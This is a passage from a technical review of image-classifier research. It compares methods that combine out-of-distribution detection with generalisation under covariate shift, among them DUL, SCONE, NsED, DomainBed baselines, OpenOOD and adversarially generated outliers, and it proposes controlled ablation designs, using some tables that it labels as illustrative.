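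The results support this design. DUL matches ordinary training in accuracy on noisy images for both datasets, and its average error over the 15 corruptions of CIFAR10 is 23.7%, compared with 23.6% for ordinary training. DUL thus preserves generalisation but hardly improves it. It is much better at detection than ordinary training, though POEM detects better than DUL on both datasets and the energy loss does so on CIFAR10.

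Zhang and colleagues also added the KL term, which holds the old prediction in place, to two other methods on CIFAR10. With the energy loss, accuracy on noisy images rose from 79.0% to 87.5%, and FPR95 rose only from 3.6% to 6.2%. With outlier exposure, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 87.4%, but FPR95 rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. The results probably differ because an energy detector can learn to reject an outlier without altering the prediction. Subtracting 3 from every logit, for example, raises the energy by 3 and leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Outlier exposure cannot do this, because it uses the class probabilities themselves to reject outliers.

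Entropy measurements show the same effect. Under the strongest noise, a network trained on ImageNet-RC outliers without DUL's regularisation had an average entropy of 2.28 on CIFAR10 images. The maximum for ten classes is 2.30, so the network's output for known objects was almost exactly what it was trained to give for outliers. With DUL, the average entropy was 1.14.

However, the spread that DUL uses for detection also rises with noise. For CIFAR10, h rose from −21.2 on clean images to −14.6 under the strongest noise, which moves known objects towards the scores that the detector rejects. The accuracies above count every noisy image, including any that the detector would reject, and the threshold for FPR95 comes from clean images. If a model labels 88 of 100 noisy images correctly but the detector rejects 40 of the 100, the user receives at most 60 correct answers. Tests of both abilities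 in the same model miss this loss unless they also run the detector on the shifted images.

Some of those rejections may be right. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that a system should discard predictions that a shift has made unreliable. In Zhang and colleagues' test with 15 corruptions, the error rate on CIFAR10 images with Gaussian noise was 53% after ordinary training, so it would make sense to reject many of them. A joint test could report the shares of shifted images that the system labels correctly, labels wrongly and rejects, which would show whether the detector rejects mainly the images that the classifier gets wrong.

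### SCONE's margin

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, use unlabelled images from the environment in which the model will work. They treat these images as a mixture of three distributions:

$$P_{\text{mix}}=(1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{\text{ID}}+\pi_c\,P_{\text{cov}}+\pi_s\,P_{\text{sem}}$$

where π_c is the share of known objects in new conditions and π_s is the share of unknown objects. Nobody tells the program which image belongs to which group.

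Their method, SCONE, rejects an image if its energy is above zero. It is trained to raise the energy of as many of the mixed images as possible above zero, under two constraints. At most about 5% of the labelled training images may have an energy above a margin η, and the classification loss must not exceed twice its starting value. An earlier method, WOODS, is the special case η = 0. Its boundary can lie so close to the training images that noisy versions of known objects are rejected. A negative η pushes the energy of the training images well below zero, which requires at least one high logit. Bai and colleagues expect the energy of similar images under covariate shift to fall too.

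They support this with a proof for two classes with logits f/2 and −f/2. Suppose that f changes by at most L per unit of feature distance, and that every shifted image lies within a distance δ of a training image with the same label. If the model classifies all training images correctly with an energy below η, and

$$\eta<-\log 2-\tfrac{1}{2}L\delta$$

then it also classifies every shifted image correctly and accepts it. With L = 10 and δ = 1, η must be below −5.7.

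The conclusion about classification is valid, because an energy this low means that f is further from zero than a shift of size δ can move it. A network could also reach the margin by scaling up its logits, but this would raise L by the same factor. The conclusion about detection is trivial, because with logits of f/2 and −f/2 the energy can never be higher than −log 2, so the detector accepts every image, including all unknown ones. The proof therefore doesn't show that the two abilities are compatible.

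The experiments provide better evidence because they measure both abilities in the same trained model. In the main experiment, the known classes came from CIFAR10. Half of the unlabelled images were noisy CIFAR10 images, and a tenth were house numbers. The tests used the same type of noise, and house numbers were again the unknown images.

| Training | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
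| Ordinary, with the energy score | 75.1% | 35.6% |
| WOODS (η = 0) | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| SCONE, η = −2 | 58.5% | 3.2% |
| SCONE, η = −10 | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| SCONE, η = −20 | 84.6% | 19.0% |

SCONE with η = −10 improves both measures compared with ordinary training. Compared with WOODS, it is 32 points more accurate but accepts five times as many unknown images, so the margin moves the model along the trade-off without removing it. Whether SCONE detects unknown images better than ordinary training also depends on the images. Its FPR95 was higher than that of the ordinary classifier's energy score on LSUN scenes (10.2% against 8.3%) but lower on Places365 scenes (37.6% against 40.1%).

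Most of the accuracy gain requires unlabelled examples of the same shift as the test images. Bai and colleagues varied the share of these examples in the mixture, π_c, while keeping the house numbers at a tenth. Without any noisy images in the mixture, SCONE scored 76.5% on noisy test images and WOODS 76.4%, so the margin made practically no difference. SCONE's accuracy rose to 78.3% when noisy images made up a tenth of the mixture and to 86.2% when they made up nine tenths. This resembles domain adaptation more than generalisation to unseen conditions. It is also unclear why more noisy images should help, because the loss treats every image in the mixture as one to reject. The network's normalisation layers may adjust to noisy inputs during training.

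In their comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained SCONE without the covariate-shifted images it was designed to use. With ImageNet-RC as the outliers, it lost 8.6 points of accuracy on noisy CIFAR10 images. On CIFAR100 it kept its accuracy, but its FPR95 was 47.6%, compared with 12.5% for DUL.

### A separate output for rejection

A classifier can also have an extra class for unknown objects, as ATOM does. If the classifier gives a tractor 60% for "unknown", 35% for "truck" and 5% for the rest, it can reject the tractor without treating all known classes as equally likely. This weakens the conflict but does not remove it, because raising the probability of "unknown" lowers the known logits in proportion to their probabilities, as the energy loss does. The largest known logit therefore still falls fastest.

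*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* includes a small test of an extra class for unknown objects, with results for detection only. A ResNet-18 learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An extra class therefore still depends on having training outliers similar to the unknown objects the system will meet.

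Some detectors use a separate output branch that shares only the earlier layers with the classifier. Zhang and colleagues say their theorem does not directly apply to such detectors, and suggest analysing the shared features instead. Training the branch can still change these features in a way that harms classification. They measure neither generalisation nor rejection for this design, and note that it usually requires retraining the classifier from scratch, whereas DUL can start from a trained one.

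### Style variation as an aid to detection

Style-shifted samples might improve detection even without outliers. If a classifier stops relying on familiar backgrounds, an unknown object on such a background should look less familiar. Fang, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection with non-semantic exploration*, build a method called NsED on this idea. They use the Fourier transform to split an image into waves of different frequencies. The amplitude, or strength, of each wave represents style, and its phase, or position, represents content. A new style mixes the amplitudes A of the image x with those of m other training images:

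$$A'=\gamma\Big[\beta_0A(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\beta_iA(\tilde x_i)\Big]+(1-\gamma)A(x)$$

The weights β_i are non-negative and add up to one, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, limits the change. For each image in a batch, the program takes several gradient steps on the β_i to raise the classification loss. It then rebuilds the image from the new amplitudes and the original phase, and trains on it with the original label. The total loss is a weighted average of the losses on the original and rebuilt images, the first two terms of the combined loss. After training, any existing familiarity score can serve as the detector.

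The method has no training target for outliers, so it avoids the conflict between certainty on known objects and uncertainty on outliers. Fang and colleagues report that it consistently improves several existing detection scores, and take this as evidence that better generalisation can help detection. Better detection alone does not establish that one model gained both abilities.

However, the range of styles is narrow. If a wave has an amplitude of 10 in the original image and between 4 and 20 in the others, then with γ = 0.5 the new amplitude must lie between 7 and 15. The search can only combine styles from the training set, so it cannot turn daytime photographs into night scenes unless the set includes night scenes.

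Like a search over channel statistics, NsED leaves background shapes unchanged. Fang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that learns to recognise dogs in parks and cats in houses, then mistakes a person in a house for a known animal. The house's outlines depend largely on the phase, which NsED preserves, so the model can still use the house as a clue.

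## Testing whether the synthetic samples caused the gain

A model trained on adversarial samples usually differs from its baseline in other ways too. It may have trained for longer, seen more varied images or used outside data, or its developers may have chosen its settings on the test set. A test of what the synthetic samples contribute therefore has to hold everything else fixed. In AdvStyle's experiments, random changes to the six statistics that the method changes adversarially brought more than half of the gain. For PAPT++ on PACS, the classifier's loss accounted for less than one point of a gain of nearly 27.

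### A controlled comparison

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the test domains and the unknown classes before training any model, and remove unknown images that show a known class.
2. Choose every setting, including the size of the perturbation and when to stop training, without using the test domains or the unknown test classes.
3. Give every version the same number of weight updates and the same number of images per update. Also run a baseline that may spend as much compute as the adversarial method.
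4. Replace the adversarial perturbations with random ones of equal size, and separately train a baseline with strong ordinary augmentation.
5. Train four versions of the model: with neither kind of synthetic sample, with style-shifted samples only, with content-shifted samples only, and with both.
6. Repeat the whole experiment with several random seeds, including the choice of settings.

The extra baseline in step 3 matters because the search uses a lot of compute. The search takes 15 steps per weight update, so a developer could use the same compute to try about 16 sets of settings for the baseline.

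Of the two controls in step 4, the random perturbation measures how much the direction found by the search contributes. If the search moves each pixel value up or down by ε, the control also moves each one by ε but chooses the sign at random, so both perturbations have the same size. A closer match is to give each image the perturbation that the search found for a different image, which also preserves any pattern in the perturbation. But random pixel noise is a weak form of augmentation, and a method can beat it and still do worse than changing the colours at random. The other control, the strongly augmented baseline, therefore tests whether the search is worth the computation it requires.

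### A worked example with four versions

The numbers in this table are made up for illustration. The same models are tested for accuracy on known objects in unfamiliar conditions and for AUROC on unknown objects.

| Version | Accuracy under shift | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of sample | 70% | 80% |
| Style-shifted only | 75% | 82% |
| Content-shifted only | 66% | 88% |
| Both | 74% | 87% |

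From the first row to the last, the method gains 4 points of accuracy and 7 of AUROC. The accuracy gain does not come from both kinds of sample, because the middle rows show that style-shifted samples alone raise accuracy by 5 points, while content-shifted samples alone lower it by 4.

If the two effects simply added up, the combined model would reach 71%. It reaches 74%, and the difference is the interaction:

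$$I = y_{\text{both}}-y_{\text{style}}-y_{\text{content}}+y_{\text{neither}}$$

For accuracy, the interaction is 74 − 75 − 66 + 70 = 3 points. Style-shifted samples raise accuracy more when the model also trains on outliers (8 points instead of 5), perhaps because they stop the model from treating familiar objects in new conditions as unknown. For AUROC, the interaction is 87 − 82 − 88 + 80 = −3 points. Style-shifted samples raise AUROC by 2 points on their own but lower it by 1 point when the model also trains on outliers.

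We can divide the total gain between the two kinds of sample by averaging each kind's effect with and without the other. Style-shifted samples contribute (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5 points of accuracy and content-shifted samples contribute (−4 − 1)/2 = −2.5, which add up to the total of 4. For AUROC, style-shifted samples contribute 0.5 and content-shifted samples contribute 6.5.

None of this credits the adversarial search yet. Suppose that a fifth model trains on both kinds of sample with random perturbations of equal size, and scores 73% and 85%. The search is then responsible for 1 of the 4 points of accuracy and 2 of the 7 points of AUROC. (HOOD's ablation lacked this control.)

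An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the noise of four scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across independent runs, three runs per version give the interaction a standard error of 1.7 points, so an interaction of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Ten runs per version reduce the standard error to 0.95 points.

### Tuned baselines on DomainBed

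The choice of settings can decide which method appears to win. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a test program for methods that train on several domains and face a new one. They argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and compare three rules:

- Training-domain validation holds back part of each training domain and picks the model that does best on these images. It assumes that the test images will be similar.
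- Leave-one-domain-out validation hides each training domain in turn. With sketches as the test domain of PACS, it would train on two of the other three domains, measure accuracy on the third, rotate, and average. The settings with the best average then train a final model on all three.
- Test-domain validation picks the model that does best on images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid benchmark. They limit it to 20 settings per method and forbid early stopping.

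For each method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings. They repeated the entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so the error bars include variation from the random search for settings. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. The table compares their ERM baseline with the best earlier results they found.

| Dataset | Best earlier result | Tuned ERM |
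|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| OfficeHome | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Besides tuning, a larger network and ordinary augmentation contributed to ERM's lead. On photographs and drawings, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a ResNet-50, whereas most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18. They also applied random crops, flips, colour changes and greyscale to the training images. RASP, for example, scored 84.7% on PACS with a ResNet-18, and its own ERM baseline scored 78.3%. A larger network with ordinary augmentation can thus match an adversarial method on a smaller one, so a fair test has to keep the network and the ordinary augmentation the same.

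Comparisons within DomainBed hold these conditions fixed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report in the later conference version, which covers fourteen methods, that none beat ERM by more than one point under the same conditions. The nine methods in the first version include ERM, IRM and worst-group training, but no adversarial data augmentation, so that version gives no direct evidence against it. Xin et al. and Wang et al. tested adversarial augmentation on similar datasets, and most of their gains on natural images were also about a point or less.

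Gains are often much larger with a single training domain, as with ASA's 16.6 points on PACS, but choosing settings fairly is also harder. Leave-one-domain-out validation is impossible with one domain. Validating on that domain favours settings that suit familiar images, so it may select a perturbation too small to be useful. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention another option from earlier work, choosing settings on all the domains of a different dataset. For example, a developer could tune the perturbation on OfficeHome and use the same value on PACS. This works only if the two datasets need similar settings.

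DomainBed also excludes augmentations that copy the test shift. In Rotated MNIST, the domains differ only in the angle of the digits, so training on rotated digits would expose the model to the test shift in advance. A style search that changes brightness and colour raises the same concern when the test shift is mostly in those properties.

### Near, far and shifted images in OpenOOD

The corresponding benchmark for detection is OpenOOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides unknown images into near and far groups. When the known classes are those of CIFAR10, the near group consists of CIFAR100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show individual objects. The far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too diverse for such a division, so the benchmark sorts its test sets by how difficult they are for detectors. SSB-hard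 and NINCO are near, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are far.

By this division, BOOD's strong results on house numbers and textures are on far tests, while GCOS did worse than VOS on the near tests between the two CIFAR datasets.

OpenOOD keeps the unknown classes for training, validation and testing separate. When CIFAR10 is the known data, researchers tune each detector's settings on 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that are not in the test set. Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scenes that overlapped with the known classes. In the first version of OpenOOD, the outliers used in training could share classes with the test outliers, so a detector could learn to recognise those classes, which is ordinary classification.

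The full-spectrum test adds covariate-shifted images of known objects to the ordinary ones, and the detector has to accept both. Suppose a detector ranks an ordinary known image above an unknown one in 95% of pairs, but a shifted known image above an unknown one in only 60%. If half the known test images are shifted, its AUROC is 77.5%, compared with 95% on a standard test, which has no shifted images. Zhang and colleagues report that the full-spectrum test is a significant challenge for all current methods, and that ordinary data augmentation helps in both tests. They also found that no detector always does best.

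A four-version comparison still needs classification accuracy alongside the full-spectrum score. OpenOOD treats unknown images as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of known images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the unknown ones. The earlier results used a definition that fixes the acceptance of known images at 95%, so their FPR95 figures can't be compared directly with OpenOOD's. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

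### How training changes the detectors

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, January 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet in different ways. It combined each model with 21 detectors that work on an already trained classifier, and tested the combinations on eight sets of unknown images. These include OpenOOD's near and far groups, two sets of handwritten digits and clothing pictures, and artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

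The table shows a selection of the models, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and test sets. The model with a perturbation limit of zero serves as the ordinary model, since that limit leaves the images unchanged. Stylised images are photographs repainted with the textures of paintings. AugMix combines several ordinary transformations, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and TorchVision 2 is a training recipe that combines CutMix with several other techniques.

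| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation limit of zero (ordinary) | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit of 0.5 | 73.2% | 87.5% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit of 3 | 62.9% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial, limit of 8 per pixel value | 54.6% | 70.6% |
| Stylised images only | 60.2% | 84.7% |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 76.7% | 88.6% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
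| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% |

Adversarial training with the original labels did not improve detection, and large perturbations made it much worse. Mixing in stylised images hardly changed detection. Krumpl and colleagues averaged over many detectors but used one trained model per recipe, so a difference of a point or less could disappear with another random seed.

Lower accuracy explains only part of the damage from large perturbations. The model trained only on stylised images is less accurate than the one trained with a Euclidean perturbation limit of 3, yet its AUROC is almost five points higher. Higher accuracy does not guarantee better detection either. Across the 56 models, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, and then declined slightly. Krumpl and colleagues found that CutMix and TorchVision 2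 compress the network's features and bring the scores of known and unknown images closer.

None of the 56 models was trained on outliers, so the study tests only whether the way a classifier learns its known classes also improves detection. It provides no evidence that style-shifted samples alone will produce a good detector, though it did not include NsED's search over image frequencies.

Krumpl and colleagues also divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The kind of unknown image accounted for 34%, the particular combination of model and detector for 21%, the model on its own for 10% and the detector on its own for 7%. A method tested with one detector may therefore show a gain only because it happens to suit that detector. Detectors that clip or rescale the network's activations, such as ReAct and SCALE, did very well on the ordinary model but lost much of their advantage on others.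 GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, was more stable. In step 5, running the four versions with one detector of each type would show whether the effect of the samples depends on the detector.

### Random style transfer as the control to beat

*Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues, 2026) provides a strong non-adversarial control for style searches. The researchers used AdaIN's exchange of channel statistics to repaint the GTAV street scenes in the style of randomly chosen paintings, and trained segmentation models on the resulting images. They tested the models on the same three sets of real street photographs as in AdvStyle's experiments.

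With 15 paintings, the method did little better than ordinary colour changes, but with 10,000 it clearly beat them. Making three versions of each image from the same 15 paintings helped less than enlarging the collection. The complexity of the paintings' textures made almost no difference, with average scores of 32.1, 32.2 and 32.2 mIoU for low, medium and high complexity.

Styles taken from paintings also did better than styles taken from the real test photographs, even though the latter should match the test more closely. Eisenhardt and colleagues suggest that a wide range of unrealistic styles forces the network to rely less on appearance.

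Their final recipe, StyleMixDG, draws from 10,000 paintings and makes several versions of each image. Four fifths of the training images are repainted, the rest are originals, and all receive random colour changes. With a ResNet-18 and three seeds, the average score was 23.1 with none of these components, 32.5 with only the large collection of paintings, and 34.4 with all of them.

| Method | ResNet-50, baseline | ResNet-50, with method | ResNet-101, baseline | ResNet-101, with method |
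|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvStyle | 27.4 | 37.4 | 31.5 | 37.3 |
| StyleMixDG | 24.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 | 41.4 |

Random style transfer has higher final scores and larger gains than AdvStyle for both networks. (Eisenhardt and colleagues give the ResNet-50 baseline as 24.8 in one table and 26.1 in another, but the gain is larger than AdvStyle's with either figure.) However, this is not a controlled comparison, because the training differed between the two papers. When Eisenhardt and colleagues changed the segmentation head and training configuration, their ResNet-50 baseline rose to 31.5 without any new augmentation.

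StyleMixDG also uses thousands of paintings and a pretrained style-transfer network, while AdvStyle needs neither. A tester could isolate the effect of the adversarial search by giving both methods the same paintings. For each training image, the control would pick one painting at random, and the adversarial version would try ten and keep the one with the highest loss. If the adversarial version were no more accurate on real photographs than the control, the gain would come from the variety of styles.

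Random style transfer can also leave images that no longer match their labels. Eisenhardt and colleagues warn that it can degrade small objects and make it impossible to distinguish classes that differ mainly in texture. With the two larger networks, the score for trains, a rare class, fell slightly even though nearly every other class improved.

### Checking the samples themselves

A gain in accuracy does not show whether the samples had the right training targets. The simplest check is to show a random selection of the samples to people who don't know the intended labels. For each image, they choose one of the known classes, "none of these" or "cannot tell". A style-shifted sample passes if they choose the original class, and a content-shifted sample passes if they choose "none of these". The test should include unaltered images, because people also misjudge ordinary photographs. If 40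 of 400 samples fail, the failure rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 13%.

A classifier that shares no training data or components with the generator can check far more images than people can, and people can label a subset to estimate how often the classifier is wrong. Researchers should also report the failure rate separately for large perturbations and for images near a class boundary, where wrong targets are more likely.

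Correctly labelled samples may still be nearly identical. To measure their diversity, a tester can compute the average distance between samples in the feature space of a separate network and compare it with the average for randomly augmented samples. But unrelated noise patterns can also score as highly diverse while teaching the model little about real subjects such as ducks or lakes, so a tester needs to check the labels as well as the distance.

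Detectors raise the further problem of artefacts. A model trained to reject generated pictures may learn to recognise traces of the generator instead of missing class content. To test for this, pass real photographs of known and unknown objects through the same generator, changing them as little as possible. The following rejection rates are constructed:

| Image | Original photograph | After the generator |
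|---|---|---|
| Known object | 5% | 60% |
| Unknown object | 30% | 95% |

The detector rejects 95% of unknown objects in images that carry the generator's traces but only 30% in real photographs. It also rejects most known objects after their images pass through the generator. The traces raise the rejection rate by 55 to 65 percentage points, while the change from a known to an unknown object raises it by only 25 to 35. A test on generated outliers alone would have overstated how well the detector rejects unknown objects in real photographs.

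For pixel perturbations, the equivalent check is to add random perturbations of the same size to known images. If the detector rejects many of the perturbed images even though people still recognise the objects, it has probably learned to reject noise.

### Adversarially generated outliers as a test

Generated outliers can nevertheless expose weaknesses that a fixed test set misses. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) searches for realistic unknown images that a detector scores as familiar. It limits the search to three kinds of variation: rotating, shifting, scaling or shearing an unknown image; changing its colours; and drawing new images from a generator trained on the unknown data.

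Gradient steps could get stuck, so the search makes a small random change to the settings and checks the detector's score. It always accepts changes that make the image look more familiar, and occasionally accepts others so it can leave a dead end. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps each and kept the most familiar-looking image from each.

The table gives AUROC with CIFAR10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown data. The pixel attack changes each value by at most 0.01. CSI, which trains without outliers, combines several scores based on self-supervised features.

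| Detector | Original images | Pixel attack | Moved or rotated | Recoloured | New images from the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| ACET | 96.6% | 90.5% | 75.3% | 86.8% | 42.5% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

Three of these detectors are almost perfect on the original house numbers and differ noticeably only on the harder tests. ATOM's training on perturbed outliers protects it from the pixel attack, and ATOM also handles moved and rotated images better than outlier exposure does. But it does no better than outlier exposure on new images from the generator. CSI does best on these generated images, but it drops to 48.4% when the unknown data are faces, while ATOM reaches 77.1%.

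Yoon and colleagues suggest that CSI resists rotation and recolouring because it was trained with similar transformations. A test that uses the same kind of perturbation as the training will therefore overstate the method's robustness. To compare the four versions fairly, a tester should use a generator that was not used in training and search for failures in each version separately. Images that fool one detector often fool others of similar design but may not fool a different type. For instance, outlier exposure and CSI each recognised the images that fooled the other.

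These scores don't measure how often a detector fails in ordinary use. If one generated image in a thousand fools the detector, 2,000 independent tries have an 86% chance of finding at least one such image. A low score can therefore reflect either a rare weakness or a common one, and testing the detector on random samples from the same generator would show how common the weakness is. The images' labels also need checking whenever the unknown classes resemble the known ones. A generator trained on house numbers is unlikely to produce a CIFAR10 animal, but one trained on unfamiliar dog breeds could easily produce a familiar breed.

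### Larger and pretrained models

Most of the gains reported for adversarial samples were measured on a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 or a smaller network. Results for transformers suggest that augmentation can help less when the baseline is stronger. Eisenhardt and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S16, a transformer of similar size, using the same segmentation head.

| Training | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S16 |
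|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| Colour changes | 37.9 | 36.5 |
| StyleMixDG | 40.7 | 40.0 |

The transformer starts 3.7 points ahead of the ResNet-50 and gains about half as much from StyleMixDG. Colour changes add only 1.3 points for the transformer, compared with 6.4 for the ResNet-50, and lower its score on two of the three test sets. Eisenhardt and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that transformers rely less on texture. An adversarial search limited to colour statistics might therefore help a transformer less, but their experiment did not include any adversarial search.

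For detection, Krumpl and colleagues also tested four ViT-B/16 models, a larger type of transformer. These were more accurate than the ResNets on ImageNet but, averaged over the 21 detectors, no better at detecting unknown images. Detectors that rely on particular activation patterns again did worse than those based on distances or feature statistics.

All four were deliberately trained only on ImageNet to keep the unknown classes out of their training data. Models such as CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on much larger datasets. Zhang and colleagues include both in OpenOOD v1.5 as a first look at how such models perform at detection. The training data of such models may already contain many examples of a class or test domain that is new to the final classifier.

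The four-version comparison still works if every version starts from the same pretrained weights, because they all share this advantage. It then measures the benefit of synthetic samples on top of pretraining. If the version with neither kind of sample already scores 97%, the samples can add at most three points, and detecting a small effect would require harder test images and more seeds. Large models still need the other controls too, because a method can change several things at once, as RUAC did with its decoder and training images.
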